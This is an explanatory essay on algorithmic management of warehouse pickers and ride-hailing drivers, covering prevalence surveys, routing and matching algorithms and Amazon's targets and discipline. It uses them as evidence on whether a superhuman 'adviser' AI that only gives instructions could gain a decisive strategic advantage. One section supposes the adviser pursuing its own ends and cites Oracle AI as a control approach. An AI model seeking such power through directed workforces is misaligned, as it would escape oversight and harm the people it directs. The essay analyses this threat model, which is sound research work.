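# Algorithmic management as evidence on machine-directed human labor

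## What is algorithmic management, and what question is it used to answer?

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do what managers do: assign, instruct, monitor, evaluate, reward or discipline workers. For example, a handheld scanner shows a warehouse worker the next shelf to visit, and a phone app offers a driver a passenger and counts down the seconds left to accept. The software need not be artificial intelligence. Much of it runs on fixed rules, and some of it does little more than fill in a shift calendar. Labor researchers study these systems for their effects on pay, autonomy and health. The systems are also the closest existing thing to a situation that some AI forecasters expect, in which a machine far more capable than any manager directs the manual work of large numbers of people.

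### From ride-hailing to ordinary employment

The term "algorithmic management" comes from *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015), a study of Uber and Lyft drivers. It refers to "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and the institutional arrangements that support the software in practice. The study drew on interviews with 21 drivers, nearly all part-time, in 13 American cities, interviews with 12 passengers, and posts from driver forums and company announcements. It matched three features of the apps to three roles of a human manager. The apps made decisions by sending each ride request to a driver (the closest one, according to Uber), who had 15 seconds to accept. They supplied information by shading the parts of the map where fares had surged. They evaluated drivers by passengers' star ratings and the share of requests each driver accepted. This let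 a few human managers in each city oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers.

The "institutional arrangements" in that definition matter because an app alone can't make a person drive to a pickup. To encourage drivers to accept requests, the companies ran occasional promotions that guaranteed an hourly wage to anyone whose acceptance rate stayed above a threshold. They could also cut off drivers whose acceptance rates and ratings fell too low.

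Lee and colleagues already mentioned warehouse workers, Starbucks baristas and UPS delivery drivers as people in a similar position. But for some years researchers used the concept mostly for platforms, the companies that match nominally independent workers with customers through an app. One reason, according to Wood's *Algorithmic Management* (2024), is that platform companies described themselves as neutral marketplaces, and the concept helped researchers show that these companies were managing a workforce. Literature reviews established only around 2020 that the same techniques had reached ordinary employment. Most research outside platforms is still about warehouses.

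Employees in conventional jobs usually experience a weaker form of algorithmic management than platform workers do. *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue* (Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk, 2025), a literature review for the EU agency Eurofound, describes platform software that controls work in real time with little human involvement, whereas software in traditional firms more often supports existing managers. At two Swedish logistics companies, for example, workers who used to get their picking lists from a manager now get detailed instructions on a handheld device, but the managers remain. Wood classifies systems by the role they leave for human managers. Under "conditional" algorithmic management the system calls on a manager to step in, under "high" it runs without needing one, and under "full" no manager can intervene. Most known cases are conditional,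 and ride-hailing is one of the rare examples of "high".

### The six functions

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of research from several disciplines, gives the most widely used description of what the software does. It starts from Richard Edwards's (1979) account of how employers control work, in which they direct workers (specifying what to do, in what order, how fast and how accurately), evaluate them, and discipline them with punishments and rewards. Kellogg and colleagues find that software does each of these in two ways, which makes six functions.

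Software directs people by restricting and recommending. Restricting means showing only some information or allowing only some actions. On food-delivery platforms, couriers could choose only among the shifts and orders that the app displayed, without fully understanding what it withheld. Recommending steers a choice but leaves it open. Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit that connects people in distress with volunteer counselors, analyzed its messages and found that the word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency aid. Its software moved such messages up the queue, which helped cut the response time for high-risk texters from 120 seconds to 39. Counselors probably would not have guessed this pattern. Algorithmic recommending is attractive because it can find such patterns, but this also leads to a common complaint, since workers often cannot see what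 a recommendation is based on.

Algorithms evaluate workers by recording what they do and rating them. In one large warehouse operation, a program in handheld scanners logged lateness and time spent searching the wrong bin, used these to score each worker, and alerted a manager when a score stayed low. Ratings draw on people's opinions as well as logs. One company gave each contractor a single "kharma" score, which combined the views of managers, peers and clients with a record of whether the contractor had met budgets and deadlines. Contractors with higher scores got better access to new projects.

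The two disciplinary functions are replacing and rewarding. Ride-hailing platforms deactivate drivers whose ratings drop below a set level, and they can do so automatically because other drivers are waiting to replace them. Rewards can be money or better assignments, but some employers also use games. One sales office ran a basketball contest in which a deal closed with a warm lead counted as a layup and one closed from a cold call counted as a jump shot. Large screens around the floor showed animations of the score.

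Kellogg and colleagues write in the tradition of labor process theory, which treats the workplace as an ongoing conflict between employers who want more effort and workers who want more autonomy. This is why their list consists of means of control. Much of the software that only helps workers find something would fit it awkwardly. But they report that a system's effects vary with how an employer uses it. At a digital marketing agency, for example, managers reduced stress and encouraged learning by talking employees through their algorithmic evaluations.

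Employers pursued most of these aims long before they had computers. The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor built a system of management on detailed instruction. *Principles of Scientific Management* (Taylor, 1911) describes his "task idea", under which managers planned each worker's job at least a day ahead and usually wrote down what to do, how to do it and how long to take. A worker who finished correctly and on time earned 30 to 100 percent extra. Taylor's best-known case is a laborer he called Schmidt, who loaded pig iron onto railroad cars at the Bethlehem Steel Company. A supervisor told Schmidt when to lift, when to walk and when to sit down and rest. His daily load rose from the gang's average of 12½ tons to 47, and his pay rose from $1.15 to $1.85. These are Taylor's own figures, in a book that argues for the method. Taylor also conceded that foremen and superintendents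 know much less than the workers under them know collectively, and he proposed to gather that knowledge and reduce it to rules that managers could apply. Today's software gathers data continuously instead of by stopwatch, and it can revise an instruction within seconds, where Taylor's planners needed a day.

### How common the systems are

Published estimates of how common algorithmic management is differ widely, mainly because the surveys count different things. For *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. According to its later summary of the results, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, 90 percent of managers in the United States said their firms had at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The average across France,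 Germany, Italy and Spain was 79 percent, and the figure for Japan was 40 percent. American firms also had more kinds of tools. In the United States, 76 percent of managers reported ten or more of the 15 kinds on the survey's list, while European firms most often had three to five.

Those 15 kinds include software that allocates schedules or records working time. The OECD's definition even covers collecting data about workers without processing it further, so an electronic time clock could qualify. The OECD attributes the high totals to this breadth.

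Surveys of workers give lower numbers. Riso and colleagues compare eight surveys from 2021 to 2025 and conclude that roughly a quarter to a third of European workers experience some form of algorithmic management. For one of the largest, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre interviewed 70,316 people across the EU. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports that 24 percent of EU workers have their working time allocated automatically. The table compares some of the European figures, including two from surveys by the EU's workplace safety agency.

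| Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Managers in four EU countries (OECD, 2024) | The firm has at least one of 15 tools | 79% |
| Managers in four EU countries (OECD, 2024) | The firm has a tool for instructing workers | 69% |
| EU workers (safety agency, 2025) | The organization uses technology to give automated instructions | 26% |
| EU workers (Joint Research Centre, 2024–25) | The worker receives automated instructions | 10% |
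| Workplaces (safety agency, 2024) | Machines or computers allocate tasks, working time or shifts | 9% |
| EU workers (Joint Research Centre, 2024–25) | Software sets the worker's speed | 5% |

The rows about instructions and speed come closest to describing a machine directing a person's next task, and they apply to one in ten or fewer of the workers who answered for themselves. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues found that only about 2 percent of EU workers face every form of digital monitoring and algorithmic management at once. Most firms have some of this software, but only a minority of workers are directed as closely as those in a large warehouse.

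### An AI that can only give instructions

Now suppose that the software were vastly better at its job than any human manager. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) discussed a related idea, the "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. They considered it as a way to keep a superintelligent system under control, and they thought that even so narrow a system would be hard to control. The case at issue here, the adviser, goes further. It is a hypothetical superhuman AI that only gives instructions or answers and depends on people to act on them. It has no robots, but it may direct a whole workforce, with instructions fitted to each person.

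*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note on how fast AI could expand physical production, describes how AI might direct human workers. Workers would wear sensors, perhaps just phones with cameras and microphones. An AI would monitor each worker and give specific advice in real time, while also improving the processes of whole factories and coordinating large projects across many sites. Davidson and Hadshar expect this to come before fully robotic factories because it requires progress only in AI's cognitive abilities. The researcher Carl Shulman has made a similar argument, in which people do physical work under an AI's direction. Davidson and Hadshar add that the speed of adoption would depend on regulation and on how readily people adapt.

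The scenario matters beyond productivity because it could give someone a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate all rivals. The phrase is associated with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The holder might be a government or company that owns the adviser, or the adviser itself if it pursued its own ends. One route is economic growth. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. Such an advantage depends on what rivals have. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Similarly, an adviser that doubled a country's output would give it a much smaller lead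 if rival countries had advisers too.

The question is whether an AI could gain, or give its owner, a decisive strategic advantage purely by telling people what to do. Such an AI can act only through other people. It has to learn about local conditions from sensors or from what people tell it. The worker then has to receive the instruction, understand it, be willing to follow it and be physically able to. Greater intelligence would improve the AI's choice of instructions, but it wouldn't increase the workers' hours or strength, and even an excellent plan has no effect if people ignore it.

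Small failures can also add up. If each of a plan's 100 steps has a 99 percent chance of going as intended, all of them have to succeed, and nobody catches a slip, the plan works about 37 percent of the time. An adviser watching through cameras should do better than that, because it would catch many slips and send new instructions, though the corrections would take time. It might also use its workforce to build robots and then need people less, but until then it would need them for every step.

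Existing workplaces provide four kinds of evidence about how well people carry out work directed by a machine: output, errors, resistance, and burnout and related harms.

Output is what people produce with algorithmic direction compared with what they produce without it. The most reliable comparisons come from field experiments, which randomly assign workers or tasks to different conditions at a real workplace. A large gain from today's fairly crude software would suggest that ordinary work leaves plenty of room for better direction. A small gain is harder to interpret. The workers may already have been close to the limits of their bodies and equipment, which would also limit the adviser, or the software may have been too weak to find the available improvements.

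An instruction is a specific direction to one worker about the next task, its method, order or timing. It can fail because it is wrong or because the worker misreads it. The software may lack soft information, which is what people on the spot know about tasks and colleagues that is not in the system's data. It may then send a picker to a shelf that everyone on the shift knows is empty. A more capable AI with better sensors should make fewer mistakes of its own, but it is less clear how far it could reduce the worker's. A deviation is a case in which a worker does something other than what the system instructed. Some deviations correct a bad instruction, and an employer who prevented them would lose that benefit.

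Evidence on resistance could show how much a machine's ability to direct workers depends on their consent. Workers refuse jobs, trick the software, slow down and organize, and in some places the law limits what the software may do to them. How much this hinders present systems may overstate or understate how much it would hinder the adviser. People might resist an AI they saw as a bid for world power much harder than they resist a scheduling app, but they might also find a superhuman persuader very hard to refuse.

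Burnout, injury and turnover (departures in a year divided by the average number of staff) affect how long any gain lasts. An experiment of a few weeks can record a pace that nobody could keep up for a year. High turnover may not harm a single employer much if software makes newcomers useful within hours and there are enough of them to hire. An adviser directing most of a country's workforce would have no such pool of replacements.

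## How does software direct a warehouse worker?

When a customer orders a phone charger and a cookbook, the warehouse's software already has a record of where both are, because the worker who put them away scanned each item and its shelf. Large online retailers often keep the same product in several places, so the software first selects which charger and which cookbook to send. It then chooses other orders to collect on the same trip, plans a route, and sends the stops one by one to a worker called a picker. The picker puts the items into a plastic tote, which travels to a packing station, where a packer boxes them. The box then leaves on a truck.

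### Grouping orders and planning the route

Collecting every order separately would waste a lot of walking. In a straight aisle that pickers enter and leave at the same end, one order might need items 10 and 70 meters from that end, and another might need items at 40 and 65 meters. Collecting them separately takes round trips of 140 and 130 meters, or 270 in all. A picker who collects both orders together walks only 140 meters, because the stops at 40 and 65 meters are on the way to 70.

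If the picker walks one meter per second and spends ten seconds taking and scanning each item, the four items take 310 seconds on two trips and 180 seconds on one. The pick rate, the number of items a worker collects per hour, rises from about 46 to 80, although the picker moves no faster. The real gain is a little smaller, since someone has to keep the two orders apart. A rising pick rate can therefore reflect better planning as well as harder work.

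The total walking distance depends on which orders share a trip. Suppose there is also a third order with items at 5 and 12 meters and a fourth with one item at 15, and the cart holds two orders. Pairing these two short orders gives 170 meters of walking in total, while either of the other pairings gives 270. With four orders, a planner can try all three pairings, but the number of possibilities grows quickly. If each cart holds four orders, there are 5,775 ways to divide 12 orders among carts, about 2.5 billion ways to divide 20, and about 3.5 × 10²⁷ ways to divide 40. The software also needs a route for each candidate group before it can compare them.

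Good methods skip most of these possibilities, but none is known to do so in every case. According to *Use statistical analysis to approximate integrated order batching problem* (2022), Gademann and van de Velde proved in 2005 that the general grouping problem is NP-hard. Therefore, no known method is guaranteed to find the best grouping in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of orders. New orders also keep arriving while the computer works, and trucks leave on schedule, so even the best grouping is useless if it comes an hour late.

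Planning a route for one picker is a traveling salesman problem, which is also NP-hard in general. Even ten shelves can be visited in 3.6 million sequences. The parallel aisles in most warehouses make the problem much easier. In 1983 Ratliff and Rosenthal published an exact method for rectangular warehouses that builds the route aisle by aisle. At each aisle, the route so far can connect to the rest in only a few ways, so the method keeps the shortest version of each and drops the others. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of aisles and stops, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Picker Routing Problem in Warehousing* (2024).

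The adviser could not shorten such a route either, because someone has to walk to the item at 70 meters and back. It would have to reduce walking in other ways, for example by grouping orders better or moving popular products closer to the entrance.

Many warehouses route their pickers by simple rules. Under the "S-shape" rule, the picker walks the full length of every aisle that contains an item and skips the rest. Under the "return" rule, the picker goes as far as the last item in an aisle and comes back out the same way. Under the "largest gap" rule, the picker enters an aisle from both ends and skips the longest stretch without a stop. In a 70-meter aisle with items at 5, 10 and 65 meters, the picker walks 70 meters under the S-shape rule, 130 under the return rule and 30 under the largest-gap rule (10 meters in and back from the front, 5 in and back from the rear). With the largest-gap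 rule, however, the picker still has to walk the first and last aisles in full to reach the rear of the building and return.

One reason to prefer simple routing rules to an exact method is that they can reduce congestion. *Solving the Joint Order Batching and Picker Routing Problem for Large Instances* (2020) points out that an exact method finds the shortest route for each picker without regard to the others, so it may send several into the same aisle.

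Planners use shortcuts for the grouping too. A common one starts with one order, then keeps adding whichever order lengthens the trip least until the cart is full. The computer can then swap orders between carts and keep the swaps that reduce walking. *Order batching using an approximation for the distance travelled by pickers* (2018) saves computing time by estimating the walking distance for each group instead of solving its route exactly. Software can also choose groups and routes in a single calculation. *Context-Aware Synthesis of Optimization Pipelines for Warehouse Optimization* (2026) includes this option and eight separate routing methods, from simple rules to exact algorithms. Research in the field continues, and *New Heuristics for Large-Scale Joint Order Selection, Allocation, Batching, and Picking* (2026) appeared in November.

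### From the plan to the worker's hands

The picker usually sees only the next stop. A handheld scanner, or a screen at a fixed workstation, shows the shelf, product and quantity.

Some warehouses direct workers by voice, which leaves both hands free. A warehouse veteran interviewed by In Practise recalled that in grocery warehouses about 30 years ago, a voice system directed pickers to each location as they drove pallet trucks. The picker typically confirms the location by reading a short code on the shelf into a microphone. In other warehouses, a lamp lights up at the right bin, sometimes with a number showing the quantity and a button to press when done. Smart glasses show the same information at the edge of the wearer's view, and some can read barcodes with a built-in camera.

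A picker with a scanner confirms each step by scanning the shelf and then the product. The device shows an error if a barcode doesn't match, and the next stop if both do. This catches many wrong items at the shelf, but a scan only confirms that a particular barcode passed in front of the reader, so it can miss a torn cover or a miscounted bin.

The scans continue at the packing station, where software may also recommend a box. Packers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba sometimes used a bigger box than the one recommended. By the time the charger and the cookbook reach the truck, the warehouse has a record of who handled them and when.

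### How scans become a rate

The software uses the same record to measure the worker. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on Cheon's two-year study of Amazon warehouse workers, conducted through three of their online communities and 16 interviews. The workers describe barcodes on every item, shelf, tote and workstation, and on the back of their own badges. A worker starts a shift by scanning the badge, which ties every later scan to that person. The software then counts the scans in each hour and measures the time between them. Some workers had to figure this out for themselves. One began to wonder only when a manager quoted the number of packages the worker had handled.

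Suppose a picker scans 190 items between eight and nine o'clock, with one gap of 12 minutes. The hourly rate is 190, although the picker worked at a rate of nearly 240 an hour for the other 48 minutes. The record contains the gap but no reason for it. The picker may have been resting, a conveyor may have jammed, or a manager may have stopped by to ask a question. A person has to find out why the gap occurred and decide whether to excuse it.

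Some jobs produce few scans. Amazon's workers distinguish "direct" roles, such as stowing (putting products on shelves), picking and packing, from "indirect" ones, such as bringing empty totes to pickers or training newcomers. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees moved from picking to carrying totes and noticed that managers had stopped scanning her badge. Her manager said they now entered her work into the computer by hand. Another, who trained colleagues, had to enter a code for her own time because the system would otherwise have recorded her as idle.

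### Targets, warnings and dismissal at Amazon

The most detailed public account of Amazon's targets is a late 2024 report by the majority staff of the HELP Committee, which is responsible for health and labor in the US Senate. The staff interviewed many workers and obtained internal documents. Their report is openly hostile to the company, and workers who volunteer for such interviews may have had worse experiences than most, but much of what follows comes from Amazon's own letters and records.

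Workers in warehouses with robots told the committee that Amazon expected them to pick as many as 450 items an hour or stow as many as 350. For one machine that seals small packages, the target was 600 an hour, or one every six seconds. Targets vary with the building, the job and the season. In the online discussions that Cheon read, the standard for new pickers was just over 200 items an hour, and the peak-season figure was 420.

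Amazon also measures "takt time", the average number of seconds between scans. At some workstations a timer restarts with every scan. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less, and another seven. A managers' screen listed stowing targets of 250 items an hour and 12 seconds per item. At 12 seconds per item, a worker would stow 250 items in 50 minutes, leaving ten minutes of every hour for everything else.

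Workers can often see how they compare with others. One received a message during her shift showing that she had averaged 262.54 boxes an hour since 6 a.m. and ranked eighth out of 63. Many workstations also have games in which workers advance by working faster.

The software also directs low-level managers. In several warehouses, a program gave them a daily list of workers to check, mostly the slowest ones, with questions to answer about each. One question was whether the worker took less than a second to read the screen and identify the number of items. When managers skipped these checks, their own bosses raised it with them.

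Amazon denies that it has "fixed quotas" or requires employees to reach specific speeds. Its lawyers told the committee that it compares each worker's weekly performance with that of others doing the same job in the same building. The slowest 5 percent may face discipline, and repeated discipline leads to dismissal, though the company says this is very rare. The process covers only entry-level workers who have spent at least 160 hours on the job in total and at least five hours on the task that week.

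The committee called the denial a word game. Amazon's statement may be literally true, but a relative threshold can put more pressure on workers than a fixed one, because there is always a slowest 5 percent, even if everyone speeds up. But the pace that puts a worker at risk can also be far below the posted target. According to an internal document from 2020, the process singled out people in the bottom 5 percent who worked at half the expected rate or less. The committee could not establish whether that condition still applied.

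Amazon told the committee that "unknown idle time" accrues when a worker is logged off for a total of at least 30 minutes without a valid reason, or is logged on but inactive. "Time off task" begins when unknown idle time exceeds one hour in a shift. In 2020, the company counted time off task from five minutes without a scan. The picker's 12-minute gap would have counted under that rule, but under the newer one it would matter only if the shift's unknown idle time came to more than an hour.

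But a worker can be disciplined well before the hour is up. On the morning of December 22, 2023, an Amazon worker accumulated 48 minutes of unknown idle time and said it came from several trips to the restroom. The manager excused 14 minutes for the walk there and back, in a building of a million square feet, and issued a first written warning for the other 34. Further warnings can lead to dismissal.

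Workers can also be fired for mistakes. In 2018 a worker at Amazon's Staten Island warehouse was written up for counting 19 products in a bin that held 20, Claims Journal reported. Six such errors within a year would have led to dismissal. An Amazon lawyer said in court papers that the company had issued more than 13,000 "disciplines" at that warehouse in the year to April 2020, when it had about 5,300 employees. That is about two and a half per job, though more than 5,300 people must have held those jobs over the year.

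Amazon has loosened and tightened these rules since then. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, it paused discipline for speed and errors. In July 2020, Public Justice (2020), a legal advocacy group, told workers they could wash their hands or use the restroom without fear of a warning for time off task. Staten Island employees later alleged in a court filing that the penalties had returned during Amazon's busiest sales week, according to Fox Business' *Amazon reinstates policy that penalizes workers for taking too many breaks*. In June 2021, Amazon announced an overhaul of its productivity targets, which Insurance Journal (2021) linked to news coverage of its injury rates.

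Amazon's own analysts noticed that during the 2020 pause, when managers could not write workers up for being slow, they wrote up more of them for behavior, attendance and safety instead.

The newest changes concern where in the building people work. In 2026 Amazon was testing a tool called Full Facility Load Balancing, which rechecks staffing about every three minutes and flags workers to move from overstaffed areas to busier ones. Shopifreaks' *Amazon is testing software that automatically reshuffles warehouse workers in real time* (2026) summarizes documents obtained by Business Insider that projected savings of nearly 7 million labor hours and $193 million a year. Amazon called the figures inaccurate and said they came from hypothetical models. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) describes another Amazon tool, an AI agent that helps warehouse operators make decisions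 more generally.

Many Amazon warehouse managers overrode the company's staffing tools. Some complained that the software pulled people away from urgent work or ignored individual employees' strengths, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (2026). Amazon's planners concluded that recommendations alone were not enough. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the same Business Insider reporting, cites a planning document that made enforcement the ultimate goal for 2026. According to another document, nobody could measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcement. That is a fair point, but enforcement would also stop managers from overriding the algorithm when they were right to do so. Amazon replied that it was testing the tools in only a few American warehouses, that managers still had the final say, and that the reported problems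 were neither widespread nor persistent.

### When robots bring the shelves

Until 2012, Amazon's pickers walked the aisles, sometimes with printed lists, according to BloombergQuint. That year Amazon bought Kiva Systems, which made robots that carry whole shelves to a worker. A warehouse in Kent, Washington, which opened in 2016, was among the first Amazon designed around the robots. It employs about 3,500 people and can handle more than a million items a day.

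A reporter for the trade publication Supply Chain Dive toured the building. The shelves, called pods, stand in a fenced area on each of four floors. A robot carries a pod to a workstation, where a projector lights up the part that holds the item to pick. The picker moves the item into a tote, which then goes to the packing area.

This removes the walking, which took most of the time in the aisle example. At the same ten seconds per item, the pick rate would be 360 an hour, compared with 80 on the best walking route. The 360 figure is illustrative, but it falls within the range of targets that workers in robot warehouses reported to the Senate committee. Most of the increase comes from the robots, and the picker's hands don't have to move any faster than before.

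Walking between shelves also gave pickers a break from reaching and lifting. A picker who stands at a station may repeat the same few movements thousands of times in a shift, which affects the risk of injury. A walking picker can also change the order of stops or avoid a crowded aisle, while a picker at a station handles the pods in the order they arrive. Because station work consists almost entirely of handling items, the time between scans is a closer measure of the worker's own speed, at least as long as the pods keep coming.

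Robots also create work that is harder to measure. At Kent, employees called floor monitors restart stalled machines and clear obstructions. When they enter the robots' area, they wear a vest that signals nearby machines to slow down and stop.

Amazon has about a million robots worldwide. At its most advanced warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana, robots let the company employ roughly 25 percent fewer people than it otherwise would have, Gizmodo reported from internal documents described by The New York Times. Amazon planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027. Handling items has been harder to automate than moving shelves. Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, in October 2025 but had stopped using it in its warehouses by the following February, Greenawalt notes in an update.

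### What makes a task easy to direct

Picking suits direction by software because the work comes in standard units, the software has a location for everything, and a machine can check the result. The pig iron loading that Taylor studied had the same advantages a century earlier. The bars were much alike, the pile and the railroad car were in plain view, and a man's output could be measured in tons.

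Standard units let the software add up work and compare workers. When some units take more work than others, a target can become unreasonable. A former Amazon packer told the Senate committee that she had 37 seconds to finish a box, whether it contained one item or 30. An employer can correct for this by weighting the boxes, but only if someone has measured how long each kind takes.

The software's record of where an item is depends on the worker who shelved it. If a stower scans one shelf but puts the charger on another, the software will send the next picker to the wrong place, and a better route won't help. If the picker finds the charger one shelf over, that information reaches the system only if the picker has a way to report it.

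The requirement that software be able to check the result rules out the most work. A scan can confirm that a parcel went into a certain bag, and a light showed one Amazon worker which bag to use. But the worker had to figure out how to fit parcels into a nearly full bag, which they compared to a game of Tetris. Training a newcomer is even harder to check, because the result appears weeks later in the newcomer's pick rate, which also depends on their own ability and effort.

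An adviser with cameras and a good command of language would need far fewer barcodes. It could recognize a charger by sight, ask a picker what was on the shelf, and judge how full a bag was. It could therefore closely direct many jobs that today's systems can't follow, such as carrying totes, cleaning or assembling furniture. These abilities would help less where the result takes time to appear. If a roofer sealed a joint badly under the shingles, out of the camera's view, even a superhuman adviser might not detect the mistake until rain leaked through.

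## How does software direct drivers who can refuse a job?

An Amazon picker who goes too long without scanning anything can get a written warning, whereas a ride-hailing driver can let a request expire and wait for the next one. Uber and Lyft classify their American drivers as independent contractors, so they decide which trips to offer and on what terms rather than ordering a driver to take a particular trip. Their dispatch software first selects a driver for each request. Pay, ratings and penalties then affect how likely the driver is to accept it.

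### Matching drivers to riders

The simplest dispatch rule sends each request to the closest free driver. Suppose driver A is 2 minutes from rider 1 and 3 from rider 2, while driver B is 3 minutes from rider 1 and 9 from rider 2. If the software pairs the closest two first, driver A goes to rider 1 and driver B goes to rider 2, and the two trips take 11 minutes in total. Sending driver A to rider 2 and driver B to rider 1 takes 6 minutes in total, because rider 1 waits one minute longer but rider 2 waits six minutes less.

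To find such pairings, the platform collects requests for a few seconds and solves an assignment problem for the whole batch. Let cᵢⱼ be the number of minutes driver i needs to reach rider j, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the software pairs them and 0 if it doesn't. With equal numbers of drivers and riders, the problem is to

minimize Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every driver i, and Σᵢ xᵢⱼ = 1 for every rider j.

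The constraints pair every driver with exactly one rider and vice versa, but the numbers are rarely equal, so some people must go unmatched. If the constraints instead allowed at most one match per person, matching nobody would minimize the objective. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* that Lyft avoids this by giving each possible pair a weight for how good the match would be and maximizing the total weight.

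There are about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways to pair 100 drivers with 100 riders, but unlike the grouping of warehouse orders, this problem has a fast exact solution. The Hungarian method, introduced in 1955, always finds the best pairing, and its computing time grows only with about the cube of the number of drivers and riders. DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company, has run it every two seconds.

Collecting requests for longer would produce better matches, but riders would wait longer to learn who was coming. The choice matters most when drivers are scarce, because the nearest free driver may be far away. A long drive to one rider keeps that driver from serving others, which makes the shortage worse. Economists call this a "wild goose chase". Holding a request for a moment, or even rejecting it, can be better than sending a driver across the city.

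A match is only an offer, so the software also has to predict refusals. *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a DiDi system in which the weight of each driver-rider pair includes the probability that the trip will be completed. Suppose a match with a nearby driver is worth 10 points and has a 40 percent chance of ending in a trip, while one with a more distant driver is worth 8 points and has a 90 percent chance. The expected values are 4 and 7.2, so the distant driver gets the offer. The system also drops pairs that are too unlikely to complete the trip, since a driver who heads toward a rider and then loses the trip has wasted time.

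Newer systems plan for refusal in other ways. In *EXHOLD*, Liu, Wan and Lu (2026) describe software that DiDi uses in Brazil to delay unpromising offers in case a better match appears. The software limits how often it delays trips that would have gone well. A platform can also offer one ride to several drivers at once, which consistently beat asking one driver at a time in simulations based on Lyft's data (*Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II*, 2026). Giving the ride to the first driver who accepted was fastest, while waiting to choose the best of those who accepted gave better matches.

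### Counting where a trip ends

Matching by pickup time doesn't account for where the trip leaves the driver. Someone who takes a passenger to a quiet suburb may then wait half an hour for another. Lyft and DiDi address this with reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own decisions. The software keeps an estimate, V, of what a free driver at a given place and time will go on to earn. In an example from Azagirre and colleagues, two drivers start in Oakland at 7 a.m. One earns $300 before logging off and the other $150, so V for that place and time is the average, $225.

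Leaving out cancellations and a discount on later earnings, the value of a trip is

fare + V(destination) − V(current location).

Suppose a driver is downtown, where V is $60. A $20 trip to a suburb where V is $35 is worth 20 + 35 − 60 = −$5. A $15 trip to the airport, where V is $58, is worth 15 + 58 − 60 = $13. These values become the weights in the matching problem, so the software favors the airport trip, although a driver who knew only the fares would prefer the suburban one.

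The software updates its estimates based on what happens to drivers. If a driver at a spot valued at $60 gets a $20 trip to a place valued at $50, the total of $70 is $10 more than expected. A system that corrects a tenth of each error would raise the $60 estimate to $61. A location's estimated value falls when drivers sit idle there. Lyft's system makes these corrections continuously, while DiDi's made them every ten seconds.

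A platform can move drivers without asking them to go anywhere by giving some passengers priority over others. If the airport will soon be short of drivers, the software can prioritize passengers who are heading there, so drivers earn a fare on the way. Lyft spent nothing extra on moving drivers this way. But the method depends on passengers already wanting to go in the right direction, and in Lyft's tests it took two to three hours to have its full effect.

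### What the field tests found

Dispatch software is hard to test because all the riders in a city share the same drivers. If only half the riders got the new matching, a better spread of drivers would also shorten the other half's waits, and comparing the two groups would understate the gain. Companies therefore switch a whole city back and forth between the old and new systems, in what is called a switchback experiment.

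DiDi ran a two-week test in five of its international cities, switching every three hours between reinforcement learning and a standard method that considered only the current batch of requests. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues report that total driver income was 1.3 percent higher under the new system and the completion rate 0.4 percent higher. Income rose by 2 percent in one large city but fell by 0.7 percent in a smaller one. The researchers suspect that looking ahead adds little where drivers and requests are sparse. After DiDi launched the system fully in one city, a comparison with other cities put the gain at 5.35 percent on a measure not named in the paper. This evidence is weaker because something else may have changed in that city.

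Lyft ran its experiment for about a month in 2021. Drivers took hours to settle into a new pattern, so Lyft had to use blocks of more than four hours, unusually long for the company, and discard data from around each switch. The share of requests it could not find a driver for fell by 13 percent, and rider cancellations fell by 3 percent. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

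The 13 percent applies only to failed requests, so the overall gain is smaller than it looks. If 5 percent of requests had previously found no driver, for example, it would mean one more match for about every 150 requests. Lyft's own totals suggest a gain of similar size, with millions of additional rides a year on a base of hundreds of millions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also puts the reliably measured gains at DiDi at around one percent, and attributes their small size to the company's already strong matching.

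A more recent test found a larger gain. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a DiDi system in which a single neural network produces all the matches in a batch. It learned partly from records of which drivers and passengers had accepted or canceled. In a 14-day test in three cities, the completion rate was 3.9 percent higher and driver income 3.0 percent higher than under DiDi's existing dispatch, although the system sent slightly fewer offers. Much of the improvement seems to come from better predictions of who will accept a match. The test switched systems every hour, so the effects of one system may have carried over into the next hour.

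Company employees wrote most or all of each of these reports, and unsuccessful tests may have gone unpublished. The figures also compare one piece of dispatch software with another, so they don't measure how much better off a driver is with software than without it.

### Making offers harder to refuse

Surge pricing raises fares where requests outnumber free drivers, which deters some riders and attracts drivers. Suppose a driver who usually earns $24 an hour is ten minutes away from a zone that pays $6 extra per trip. The unpaid drive costs $4 of working time, so it is worthwhile if the premium is sure to last. But other drivers can see the surge too, and if the premium has only a 50 percent chance of lasting until the driver arrives, it is worth $3 on average and the driver should stay put. Surge pricing does move Uber's drivers, according to a 2018 study by Lu, Frazier and Kislev cited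 in *Driver Surge Maps for Supply Rebalancing with Downstream Matching* (2026).

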